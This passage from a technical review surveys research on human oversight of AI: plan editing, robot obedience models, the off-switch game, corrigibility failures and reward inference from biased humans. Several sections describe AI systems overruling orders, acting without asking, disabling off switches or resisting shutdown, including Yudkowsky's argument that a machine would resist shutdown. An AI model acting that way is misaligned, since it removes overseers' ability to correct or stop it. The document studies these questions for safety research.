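The contrast between the two experiments fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse when the AI outperformed people. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.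 Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, as in the 2017 experiment, and crowdworkers gained less than other participants. These are correlations across very different studies, so they don't establish why the two experiments had different results.

### Correcting part of a plan or all of it

A user who finds a fault still has to get the machine to correct it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied plans that divide a question among four specialised programs, for web search, mathematics, coding and everyday reasoning. The user sees the plan as boxes joined by arrows. Thirteen people from one industrial research lab, all at least daily users of language models, each revised eight plans that could contain errors.

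For half the plans, participants could edit boxes by hand or give written feedback on the whole plan. For the other half, they could also give feedback on a selected part, or ask the model to merge or split steps. Participants reported less mental effort with the extra tools, but 64% of their final answers were correct, compared with 71% without the tools. With 13 people, that gap could easily be chance. Sessions lasted between 70 minutes and nearly three hours, and participants checked results less carefully as they tired.

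The main findings on the scope of feedback come from a separate test without users. The researchers made 1,150 test cases by introducing known errors into 200 correct plans, and generated an instruction for fixing each error. A language model saw and rewrote the whole plan when given global feedback, but only the selected part when given targeted feedback. On mathematics problems, the revised plans gave the right answer 84% of the time with global feedback and 55% with targeted.

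Targeted feedback was slightly better than global rewriting for changing the description of a single step (90% against 86%), but far worse for restoring a missing step (13% against 86%), which also changes how the neighbouring steps connect. Letting the model see the whole plan but rewrite only the selected part raised the overall figure to 66%. Targeted feedback left the rest of the plan untouched, but global rewriting also preserved at least 97% of the other steps on average.

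One participant avoided asking for a full rewrite for fear of ruining the plan, comparing it to "rolling a dice", although full rewrites were the most accurate method in the tests. But every instruction in the tests described the right repair, which assumes a near-optimal human, whereas real users have to find the fault first.

### Experts and newer models

The participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* were not experts in banking or repairs, so the study doesn't show how well specialists would edit plans in their own field. Six tasks are also too few to represent everyday planning. All three flawed plans were for tasks that pilot participants had rated as riskier, so the effect of a flawed plan is hard to separate from the effect of perceived risk.

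Expertise seems to help people find hidden faults. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediates 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Likewise, the crowdworkers' familiarity with language models did not predict the quality of their plans. A person's skill at the task would therefore be a better guide to how far to trust their corrections than how often they use AI.

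GPT-3.5-turbo is also far behind current models. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* compares three models that each wrote 200 plans. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 67 that were faulty or unreadable, GPT-4o-mini 28 and GPT-5-mini 5. Based on the rates from the supervised groups above, editing would raise accuracy by about 1 percentage point if a third of plans were flawed, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, but lower it by nearly 3 points if 2.5% were flawed, as with GPT-5-mini. The second estimate assumes that people damage good plans as often as before.

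Rarer faults may also be harder to catch. The programmers fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 cases when they had one correct result in between.

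## Whether a machine should follow orders that may be mistaken

The assistant whose plans the crowdworkers edited could have done better by refusing the harmful edits, if it had been able to tell them from the useful ones. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when a machine does better by refusing an order.

In their model, a person supervises a robot, which can be any autonomous system. In each round the person orders one of several actions, and the robot carries out that action or a different one. The person and the robot share a reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot has to infer it from the orders, some of which may be mistaken. As with the arm that carries coffee, the reward is a weighted sum of features. Nothing the robot does in one round affects the next.

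The person is Boltzmann-rational, but the paper's rationality parameter is the reciprocal of β in this reference. A value of zero in the paper means perfectly rational, and higher values mean more random. The paper's usual setting of 2 is β = 0.5 here.

Milli and colleagues use two measures. Obedience (O) is the probability that the robot carries out the order. The autonomy advantage (Δ) is the average extra reward the robot earns by making its own choice:

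O = P(robot's action = order)

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(order)]

A robot that always obeys has O = 1 and Δ = 0, so no robot can gain an advantage without sometimes disobeying.

### What a robot gains by disobeying

The ideal robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function, updates these by Bayes' rule after every order, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Milli and colleagues prove that its autonomy advantage is never negative. They also prove that it always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational:

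O = 1 in every round ⇔ every order is the best one available

If a person always orders the best action, each order rules out every reward function under which another action would have been better. The latest order is best under all the remaining reward functions, so the robot obeys it. If the person sometimes errs, the robot eventually learns the reward function well enough to recognise the errors, provided it gave the true one some probability at the start.

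A made-up example shows how the gain depends on the person giving the orders. Suppose the same two options come up every round, one is worth 2 more than the other, and the robot initially considers each equally likely to be the better one. Its best policy is to follow the majority of the orders so far. It obeys the first order, but it disobeys the third if the first two were both for the other option. The table gives the robot's autonomy advantage.

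| | Third order | Ninth order | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (person right 88% of the time) | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| β = 0.2 (person right 60% of the time) | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

The less rational person makes more mistakes, so the robot eventually gains more by avoiding them. But that person's orders also carry less information, so the gain arrives more slowly. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. For any robot whose estimate of the reward function converges on the truth, Δ approaches E[R(best action) − R(order)], and obedience approaches the probability that the order is the best action.

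### When the robot's model is wrong

These guarantees assume that the robot has a correct model of the person. Milli and colleagues consider it almost certain that a real robot's model will be wrong, and the rest of their paper examines the consequences.

A wrong β does no harm to a robot that uses maximum likelihood, which means picking the reward weights that make the orders so far most probable, without any prior. The error only rescales the inferred weights, which leaves the best action unchanged. It can change what the ideal robot does, because that robot weighs the orders against its prior, and β determines how much they count. The proof that maximum likelihood is unaffected assumes a person who follows the Boltzmann formula with a single fixed β, so it doesn't cover systematic bias. The paper acknowledges that real people do not fit the formula.

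A robot has a worse problem when its reward function omits some of the features the person cares about. For example, a car choosing among ten routes might have a reward function that contains only journey time, although its owner also cares about the scenery. Whatever weight the car puts on time, either the fastest or the slowest route comes out best. If the owner orders a pretty route of middling length, no reward function available to the car can justify it, so the car treats the order as a mistake and takes another route. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and their autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning they would have done better to obey every order.

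Irrelevant features have the opposite effect. If the car also counted bridges, it would have more ways to explain an odd order and would obey more often. After enough orders, it would learn that bridges don't matter and still reach the full autonomy advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test for missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot with only one order to learn from will obey it whenever some set of weights makes that order the best choice. The proof assumes a cap on the size of the weights. The robot therefore obeys every order during a trial period and calculates whether it would have obeyed each one if it had received no others. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, its features are probably adequate, and it begins to use its own judgement. Otherwise it keeps obeying permanently. With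 a trial period of ten orders, robots with missing features earned more reward than they did without the test, and robots with the right features did as well as before. The ideal robot has no equally simple test, because its prior can lead it to disobey even a sensible first order.

The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err towards obedience in the meantime. An obedient robot's errors are limited to the person's own mistakes, whereas a robot that decides for itself using a bad model can do worse, and may keep doing so because it dismisses the orders that would have corrected it.

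### The off-switch game

Often a machine gets no order unless it asks for one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off. Disabling the off switch counts as acting at once. The robot aims to maximise the person's reward but is unsure what the action is worth to them. Switching off is worth zero.

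Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A perfect overseer would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to one is worth 6. An overseer who makes the wrong decision with probability e blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones:

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

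This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The threshold is 0.4 because acting at once turns out badly 40% of the time, and when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer if the person errs less often than it would. A Boltzmann-rational overseer facing a gap of 10 meets that standard with a β of only about 0.04. PGPlanner asks its expert without first making this comparison.

The comparison depends on the robot's confidence and the stakes. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +10 rather than −10, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. If the bad outcome is −100 instead, it can defer to someone who errs up to about 34% of the time. The same trade-off applies to editing plans.

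Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value should defer only to a perfectly rational person. For cases in between, they assume that the robot's estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and derive:

gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

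Here s is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, averaged over the robot's estimate, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. The paper's example is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. There is little uncertainty in the car's estimate of what it should do, and the toddler's button presses are nearly unrelated to how well it is driving, so the car shouldn't offer a switch.

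In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that increased its incentive to defer but reduced its value to the person, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The reduction in value was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested a robot that learns a person's preferences from comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone comparisons. The robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences, but it deferred in some runs with each of three methods that track uncertainty.

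A difference in how the robots get human input explains the apparent contradiction with the case for maximum likelihood, which also produces a single estimate. In the model by Milli and colleagues, the person gives an order every round, and the robot takes it into account before acting. The robot in the risotto study has to decide whether to ask. Because it treats its estimate as certain, it calculates that asking has no benefit and some risk of producing a wrong answer.

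### A machine that misjudges its overseer

Both models allow a robot to overrule someone it judges incompetent, and that judgement may be wrong. Suppose the overseer in the worked example errs 10% of the time, but the robot estimates 50%. Deferring is actually worth 5, but the robot values it at 1, so it acts at once and gets an average of 2. Since it never asks, it gets no answers that could correct its estimate.

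A mistake about the goal can also produce a mistake about the person. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, give the example of a machine convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the machine puts the request down to a bias against admitting to plain tastes. (CIRL is the family of models that includes the off-switch game, and corrigibility means accepting correction and shutdown.)

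Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a case in which no order helps. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. A robot with the error takes the risky action regardless of its orders, so the loss of 50 occurs in 5% of all cases and lowers the expected reward by 2.5. That is more than the person can ever gain, so the expected reward is negative whatever the person does. Ordering a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores the order even though, in its model, the person gives the best order at least 99% of the time. The theorem that autonomy never hurts fails here because it requires correct beliefs about the reward, and this robot can't learn them from any number of orders.

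Carey also shows how a robot could pass the test for missing features and still be dangerous. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one under the same name. During the trial period, it appears to predict the person's orders perfectly. Once the trial ends, it performs the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

Carey's remedy is a small, separately verified module that carries out shutdown orders whatever the rest of the system calculates. In the example, this raises the expected reward to 0.9, because the person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it takes the risky one. But a faulty robot may avoid situations in which the module can act, and Carey found no satisfactory way to remove that incentive. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference and access to the off switch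 separate objectives, so they no longer depend on the machine being unsure what people want. The same paper proves that accepting correction and being beneficial are logically independent, so a fully obedient machine can still do harm if its overseer gives bad orders.

Freedman and Gleave accept that deference is fragile but doubt that its failures must be catastrophic. If a person wrongly orders a shutdown 10% of the time, a machine that accounts for this error rate may sometimes ignore the order, and people are likely to make more errors as plans get longer and harder to judge. But in the cases they examined, machines that didn't shut down usually paused or sought more information, and were unlikely to go ahead with the rejected action. They also argue that strict deference would make a household robot unbearable, because it would ask permission before picking up each mug. Their reply depends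 on the machine having a realistic measure of its own uncertainty, which Carey's faulty robot lacks.

Researchers also disagree about whether a machine would still let people switch it off once it has little left to learn about their preferences. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of this approach, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the obedience and off-switch papers. Yudkowsky argues that a machine whose method for learning preferences is slightly wrong would do better, by its own standard, to resist shutdown, extract the remaining information from people and then act alone. Russell replies that it would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. However, that paper partly supports Yudkowsky's objection. If the robot can learn about the person's preferences in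 other ways, it may have an incentive to disable the switch first and gather the information afterwards.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) ask what people must get right for a machine's obedience to be safe. They call a person vigilant if that person orders a shutdown whenever stopping is better than continuing, given the information the person has. They prove that a machine leaves people in control if and only if it obeys shutdown orders and ensures that people are vigilant. This holds even if people's preferences change, provided the changes don't make them less vigilant. A machine that only infers what people want can fail this test, because it may shut down at the right times without ever responding to their orders.

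Vigilance is a one-sided version of the near-optimality assumption. It allows people to order any number of needless shutdowns but requires that they never miss a necessary one. That requirement is still demanding. The programmers who missed most of the hidden faults in an agent's code would not have met it.

### When the machine has information that the person lacks

Even a perfectly rational person can give a bad order if they can't see what the machine sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

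| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though the user makes no reasoning errors.

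If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, the user could make every decision correctly, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, when one side has all the relevant information the other has, that side can safely decide alone. When neither side has all of the other's information, giving the person more doesn't always make the machine defer more. In a variant with three system versions, letting the user see the full version number raised the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant, which had always waited before, then ran one type of code without asking.

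*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which a person has the authority to prevent an accident but doesn't use it. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which makes the action worth −840. On a sound shelf it would be worth +430. The floor operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the action looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. The operator would let the robot proceed even if it asked, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls.

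The operator would intervene if the chance of a hazard seemed higher than about 34%, so a small piece of evidence would be enough. The robot's question can provide that evidence if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a problem. The operator then stops the action, which prevents the accident. If the robot asked about every shelf, its questions wouldn't help the operator tell dangerous shelves from safe ones.

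## Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

A robot that overrules mistaken orders, like the one Milli and colleagues modelled, depends on a description of how people choose and where they go wrong, and no such description will be exact. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how inexact it can be before the inferred reward is useless.

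KL divergence measures how much the person's real choice probabilities differ from the ones the system assumes. The system infers the reward weights by maximum likelihood from a record of the person's actions. Its error is the squared distance between the inferred weights and the true ones.

### A tiny difference with a large effect

The first theorem is bad news. It concerns people who choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. Take any assumed model, any record of actions and any limit on the divergence, however small. Hong and colleagues prove that there is always a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation, for whom each recorded action is the most likely one, and about whom the system is badly wrong:

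squared error > ½ × the largest squared distance between any two sets of weights

The proof constructs this person by changing the assumed model only in very narrow bands around the recorded actions. In the paper's example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a single weight determines whether high or low numbers are better. This person prefers low numbers but has an odd attraction to a tiny band around 1. The one recorded choice is 1, so the system wrongly infers that high numbers are better. Narrowing the band brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but the system still reaches the same wrong conclusion.

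Such a person is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. The bands are also so narrow that the person would rarely act within them, so a record containing only such actions would be very unlikely. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers everyone, but it is no reason to think that ordinary biases do this much damage.

### When small errors stay small

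The second theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Suppose someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to prefer vanilla. More exactly, as a reward weight rises, the logarithm of each action's probability must follow a curve that bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. An action that has started to lose its appeal can then never regain it. If both the real person and the assumed model meet this condition:

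expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average is over the situations the person actually encounters. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.4, and halving the divergence halves this limit. The theorem leaves out error from too little data, because Hong and colleagues define the true weights as those a correct model would infer from the same record. They also assume that only one set of weights fits best.

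The value of c falls as people become more predictable, because someone who almost always picks the better option reveals little about how much better it is. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first. This is 0.25 when the options are equally good, but only 0.018 when one is worth 4 more than the other and is picked 98% of the time. If gaps can be that large, 2/c is about 113.

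Log-concavity can fail even for a near-optimal person. In the paper's counterexample, a walker stands in the centre of a three-by-three grid, and the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Researchers can't easily check for log-concavity in a real person, because it depends on how that person would act if they had different reward functions. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the limit when log-concavity fails could produce catastrophically bad inferences without anyone knowing.

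They also prove that, for two particular biases, false beliefs about what actions lead to and short-sightedness, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias. But the multipliers are huge. With the numbers from their grid tests (five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 2%), the multiplier for false beliefs is 75,000. The evidence that ordinary biases do only modest harm therefore comes from experiments.

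### Tests on grids and a lunar lander

In the first experiments, a simulated person crosses an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal worth 3. They can get trapped in lava on the way, or stop at a waypoint worth 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The system has to infer what the goal is worth. One simulated person underestimates the chance of slipping and heads for the goal even when stopping would be wiser. Another is short-sighted and settles for the waypoint. In both cases, the system assumes the person is noisily optimal. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred value grew with the bias, but it was small when the person's behaviour differed only slightly from what the system assumed.

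The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system inferred the pad's position from how the pilot flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged their sideways thrust, and others had not finished learning the game.

Ten real people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human. As they gradually changed the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation, the error in the pad's inferred position shrank.

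These results are encouraging but narrow. In every test the system had to infer only one number. The test with human data improved the model by mixing in more and more of the right answer, whereas a psychologist who refines a theory of human error may fix one fault and introduce another. Pooling the flights also hides differences between the players, a problem that recurs when developers pool annotators' judgements.

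### Too much noise or the wrong kind

Some errors in the model do much less harm than others of the same size. If a person acts near-optimally apart from Boltzmann noise, a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this mistake does not change the ranking of all possible policies, even in tasks with many steps.

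A made-up example shows the difference between underestimating noise and missing a bias. Option A pays 3 next month, option B pays 2 today and option C pays nothing. Two people both care as much about next month as about today, and both have β = 0.5. The first chooses without bias and picks A 55% of the time, B 33% and C 12%. The second is short-sighted and gives next month's reward half weight when choosing, so they pick A 36% of the time, B 47% and C 17%. The system wrongly assumes β = 1 for the first person. For the second, it has the right β but doesn't know about the short-sightedness.

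| Option | True value | Inferred for the first person (wrong β) | Inferred for the second person (unknown bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong β halves the values but leaves A ranked first, whereas the unknown bias makes B rank first whatever the value of β.

However, the harmless error is larger by the measure Hong and colleagues use. The squared distance from the true values is 3.25 for the first person and 2.25 for the second. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to this measure because two reward functions can be far apart and rank everything identically, or close together and rank everything in opposite orders. They also object that many reward functions fit the data equally well in most real cases, and that nobody has shown when to expect strong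 log-concavity. They instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward.

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of error and the model of a perfectly optimal person to none, but no standard model is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of the effects of actions. This seems to conflict with the grid tests, where such errors did limited harm. Part of the explanation is how much the system has to infer. Many reward functions produce identical behaviour at one discount rate and different behaviour at another, so a system that assumes the wrong rate can infer a reward function far from the true one. In the grid tests, the system could only be wrong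 about the value of a single goal.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) cover a milder case in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their system chooses the conditions in which an expert demonstrates a task, so that the inferred reward still works when conditions change. They extend their guarantee to an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal and behaves as if pursuing a nearby one. The loss then has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and the other is proportional to the expert's own shortfall and remains however many demonstrations there are. A wrong β is a special case, because the system acts with the same noise it attributes to the expert, so the scale of the rewards affects how it behaves. The limit on that loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so the limit when β is 10% off is about a twenty-fifth of the limit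 when it is 50% off.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a system cannot learn both a person's goals and their biases from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes any biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. Someone who always takes tea rather than coffee may want tea and choose well, want coffee and always choose the worse option, or want neither and act from habit. All three accounts can predict the same choices in every situation, so watching the person for longer doesn't help tell them apart.

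Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that preferring simplicity makes matters worse. A few more lines turn a program for the person's behaviour into a trivial account in which the person wants exactly what they do and never errs. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few lines, so an account with the opposite goal is about as simple as the true one. The true account must include a long list of human biases, which makes it longer than the trivial ones. This part of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any account short. Whatever the system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

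Their remedy is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's goals or biases that cannot be inferred from observation. They note that people call each other irrational and often agree about it, so people must already share some of these assumptions. For instance, when a smoker says they wish to quit, most listeners trust the statement over the smoking. The statement is behaviour too, so trusting it more requires a normative assumption.

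Other replies try to assume less. One is to learn people's biases from their behaviour across many similar tasks. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and, according to Hong and colleagues, found it difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Another reply treats biases as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely hard in practice, and add that it would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

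The stability theorem suggests a further reply, that an approximate model of the person is good enough, but this helps only researchers who have some reason besides the model's fit to the data to believe that it is close. A system that assumes people always choose the worse option can explain the tea drinker's record perfectly by concluding that they want coffee. The divergence in the theorem would be large here, because it compares the system's model with the correct one at the person's true reward, but nobody could calculate it from the record without already knowing what the person wants.

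### The cost of treating bias as noise

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) met the same obstacle in *Human irrationality* when they wanted to measure how much a wrong model worsens reward inference, so they used simulated people instead. Each simulated person had one of eight departures from rationality, including random noise, optimism, loss aversion, an inflated sense of control and several forms of short-sightedness. The main tests used 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions each. The score was the average of −log(probability the system gave to the true reward function), which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

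When the system treated a person's systematic errors as random, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. For example, a walker is on a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom, but looks at most four steps ahead and sees only the bottom one. A system that assumes random errors takes the walker's trip to the bottom as evidence that the top reward can't be much better, although the walker never compared the two.

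Knowing the type of bias recovered much of the loss, often even when the system misjudged the bias's strength. In the example with payments today and next month, suppose the system knows that the second person discounts the future. Dividing A's apparent value of 1.5 by any discount below 0.75 ranks A first again. The true discount is 0.5, so the system's estimate can be well off and still give the right ranking. Chan and colleagues also gave the system the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a fixed horizon for someone who discounts each step, and it still did better than when it assumed random error. A designer may therefore gain more from roughly identifying the kind of mistake than from estimating β precisely.

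### Options the person never had

The system can also be wrong about someone who makes no errors. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

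In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a person who hates lava must choose between a path that crosses five squares of it and one that crosses six, and takes the first. If the robot's model wrongly shows the second path crossing only one square, the robot infers that the person likes lava.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this on four 20-by-20 grids. They measured regret, the reward a robot loses through its false belief about the options. Mean regret was highest, at 2.06, when the robot imagined a best option that didn't exist and was also unaware of some of the person's real options. The maximum in that case was 24.7. When the robot imagined a better option but knew about all the real ones, the mean was 0.23. When the best option was really available, but the robot imagined some other options and was unaware of some real ones, the mean was about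 zero. The median was zero in every category, so most errors made no difference, but a few were disastrous.

They recommend assuming too many options rather than too few, because the robot then has worse alternatives to compare with the person's choice. If someone picks an option missing from the robot's list, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. Most of these tests used randomly generated lists, but one was based on a plausible human habit. People tend to think of a goal as the end, so the simulated person considered only routes that ended there. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and wrongly inferred that the person had also rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether, which led to a regret of 0.67.

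### Mistakes that carry information

An imperfect expert's choices can show how much better one option is than another. An expert who always picks the best option shows only which one is best. A Boltzmann-rational expert sometimes picks the second-best option, and does so more often when the two are closer in value.

Chan and colleagues found that, with enough data and a correct model of the person, every type of irrationality except loss aversion could, at some strength, make the person's goals easier to infer than perfect rationality would. They also tested a simulated driver with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much they valued speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to much the same merge between two cars, and the system gave the true one a typical probability of 25%, no better than a guess. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a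 strong taste for speed led to overtaking off the road, and that probability rose to 50%. The researchers suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they teach a robot. But this benefit requires a precise model of the irrationality, so it is harder to obtain than the protection that comes from knowing the rough type.

A limit on how bad an expert is can also be useful, without any account of why. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider a racing team that can watch a top professional and several weaker drivers, and knows roughly how far each falls short. Take a choice between two actions whose rewards, r₁ and r₂, lie between 0 and 1. If the optimal expert picks the first, then r₁ ≥ r₂, which leaves half of all possible pairs. If a second expert picks the other action and is known to lose at most ξ by it, then also:

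r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ

With ξ = 0.2, only 18% of the pairs remain. A second expert who copied the first would add no information. An expert with ξ = 1 wouldn't add any either, because the difference can't exceed 1. The most informative expert acts differently from the best one but does almost as well.

The method needs one expert who is truly optimal and a reliable limit, ξ, on how far each of the others falls short. Lap times might supply such limits for racing drivers, but many tasks have no such measure. If the second expert actually falls short by 0.4, a claimed ξ of 0.2 is too tight and excludes the true reward function. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the set of possible rewards takes more data when there are several experts.

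People who are still learning make mistakes that shrink over time. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a viewer who tries many kinds of film before discovering a taste for thrillers. They first assume only that the viewer's average loss per choice approaches zero. A system can then do almost as well as the viewer by copying the most recent choice, but no system is guaranteed to recover the full reward function, because someone who settles on thrillers may dislike all other films or like them just as much.

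More is possible if the viewer chooses by the Boltzmann formula from estimates that converge on their true tastes. The system counts how often the viewer picks each option and works backwards:

estimated reward of a = (1/β) × (log share of a − average log share) + constant

If the viewer's own error shrinks at a typical rate, a hundred times as many choices reduce the system's average error roughly tenfold, and the early exploration comes to have little effect. The guarantee assumes that the system knows β, and it weakens when the viewer rarely picks some options. It also doesn't cover a bias the viewer never unlearns.

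### Finding what a person taught poorly

Some systems try to identify from the demonstrations where a person's teaching was weak. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) presents a method based on consistency across demonstrations. In the coffee-carrying example, the cup's distance from the laptop would vary little between demonstrations, but its distance from people would vary widely. The robot then explains in ordinary language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered the reward better than asking at random.

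A feature, such as the distance to an apple on the table, can also vary because the person doesn't care about it. To remove such features, the method has a language model read the task description and filter out those that seem irrelevant. This filtering adds an assumption about what people want that the demonstrations alone could not provide.

In a follow-up, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons, which are less work for someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the feature. The robot keeps its conclusions about well-taught features, discards its conclusions about poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks mainly about what it still needs to learn. In simulations, this beat standard questioning by 13% on average after five questions, and by 31% in the best case.

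Twelve people also tried the system, and the robot learned more from their answers when it told them which feature to attend to. The researchers gave the robot a correct list of the poorly taught features, so they tested its questions but not its ability to identify those features. In the simulations, where the robot had to identify them itself, it sometimes listed a well-taught feature by mistake and discarded good information. Telling people where to look could also backfire when only one feature was poorly taught. Performance peaked after a few questions and then fell, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others.

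Consistency is also an imperfect sign of good teaching. If a person consistently held the cup too close to the laptop, the robot would class that feature as well taught and never ask about it.

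## Weighting experts whose track record is known

A system with no right answers to check people against must rely on indirect signs of good teaching, such as consistency. If someone knows the answers to even a few questions, they can ask every expert those questions, count the mistakes, and use the theory of weighted voting to calculate how much more weight to give the better experts.

### The best weights for yes-or-no votes

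Suppose several experts vote on whether a plan will work, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, a yes from an expert who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a no divides them by 9. For an expert who is right 60% of the time, the factor is 1.5. If the experts err independently, these factors multiply together, so their logarithms add up. The more probable answer is then the one whose supporters have the larger total weight, where an expert who is right with probability p has:

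weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

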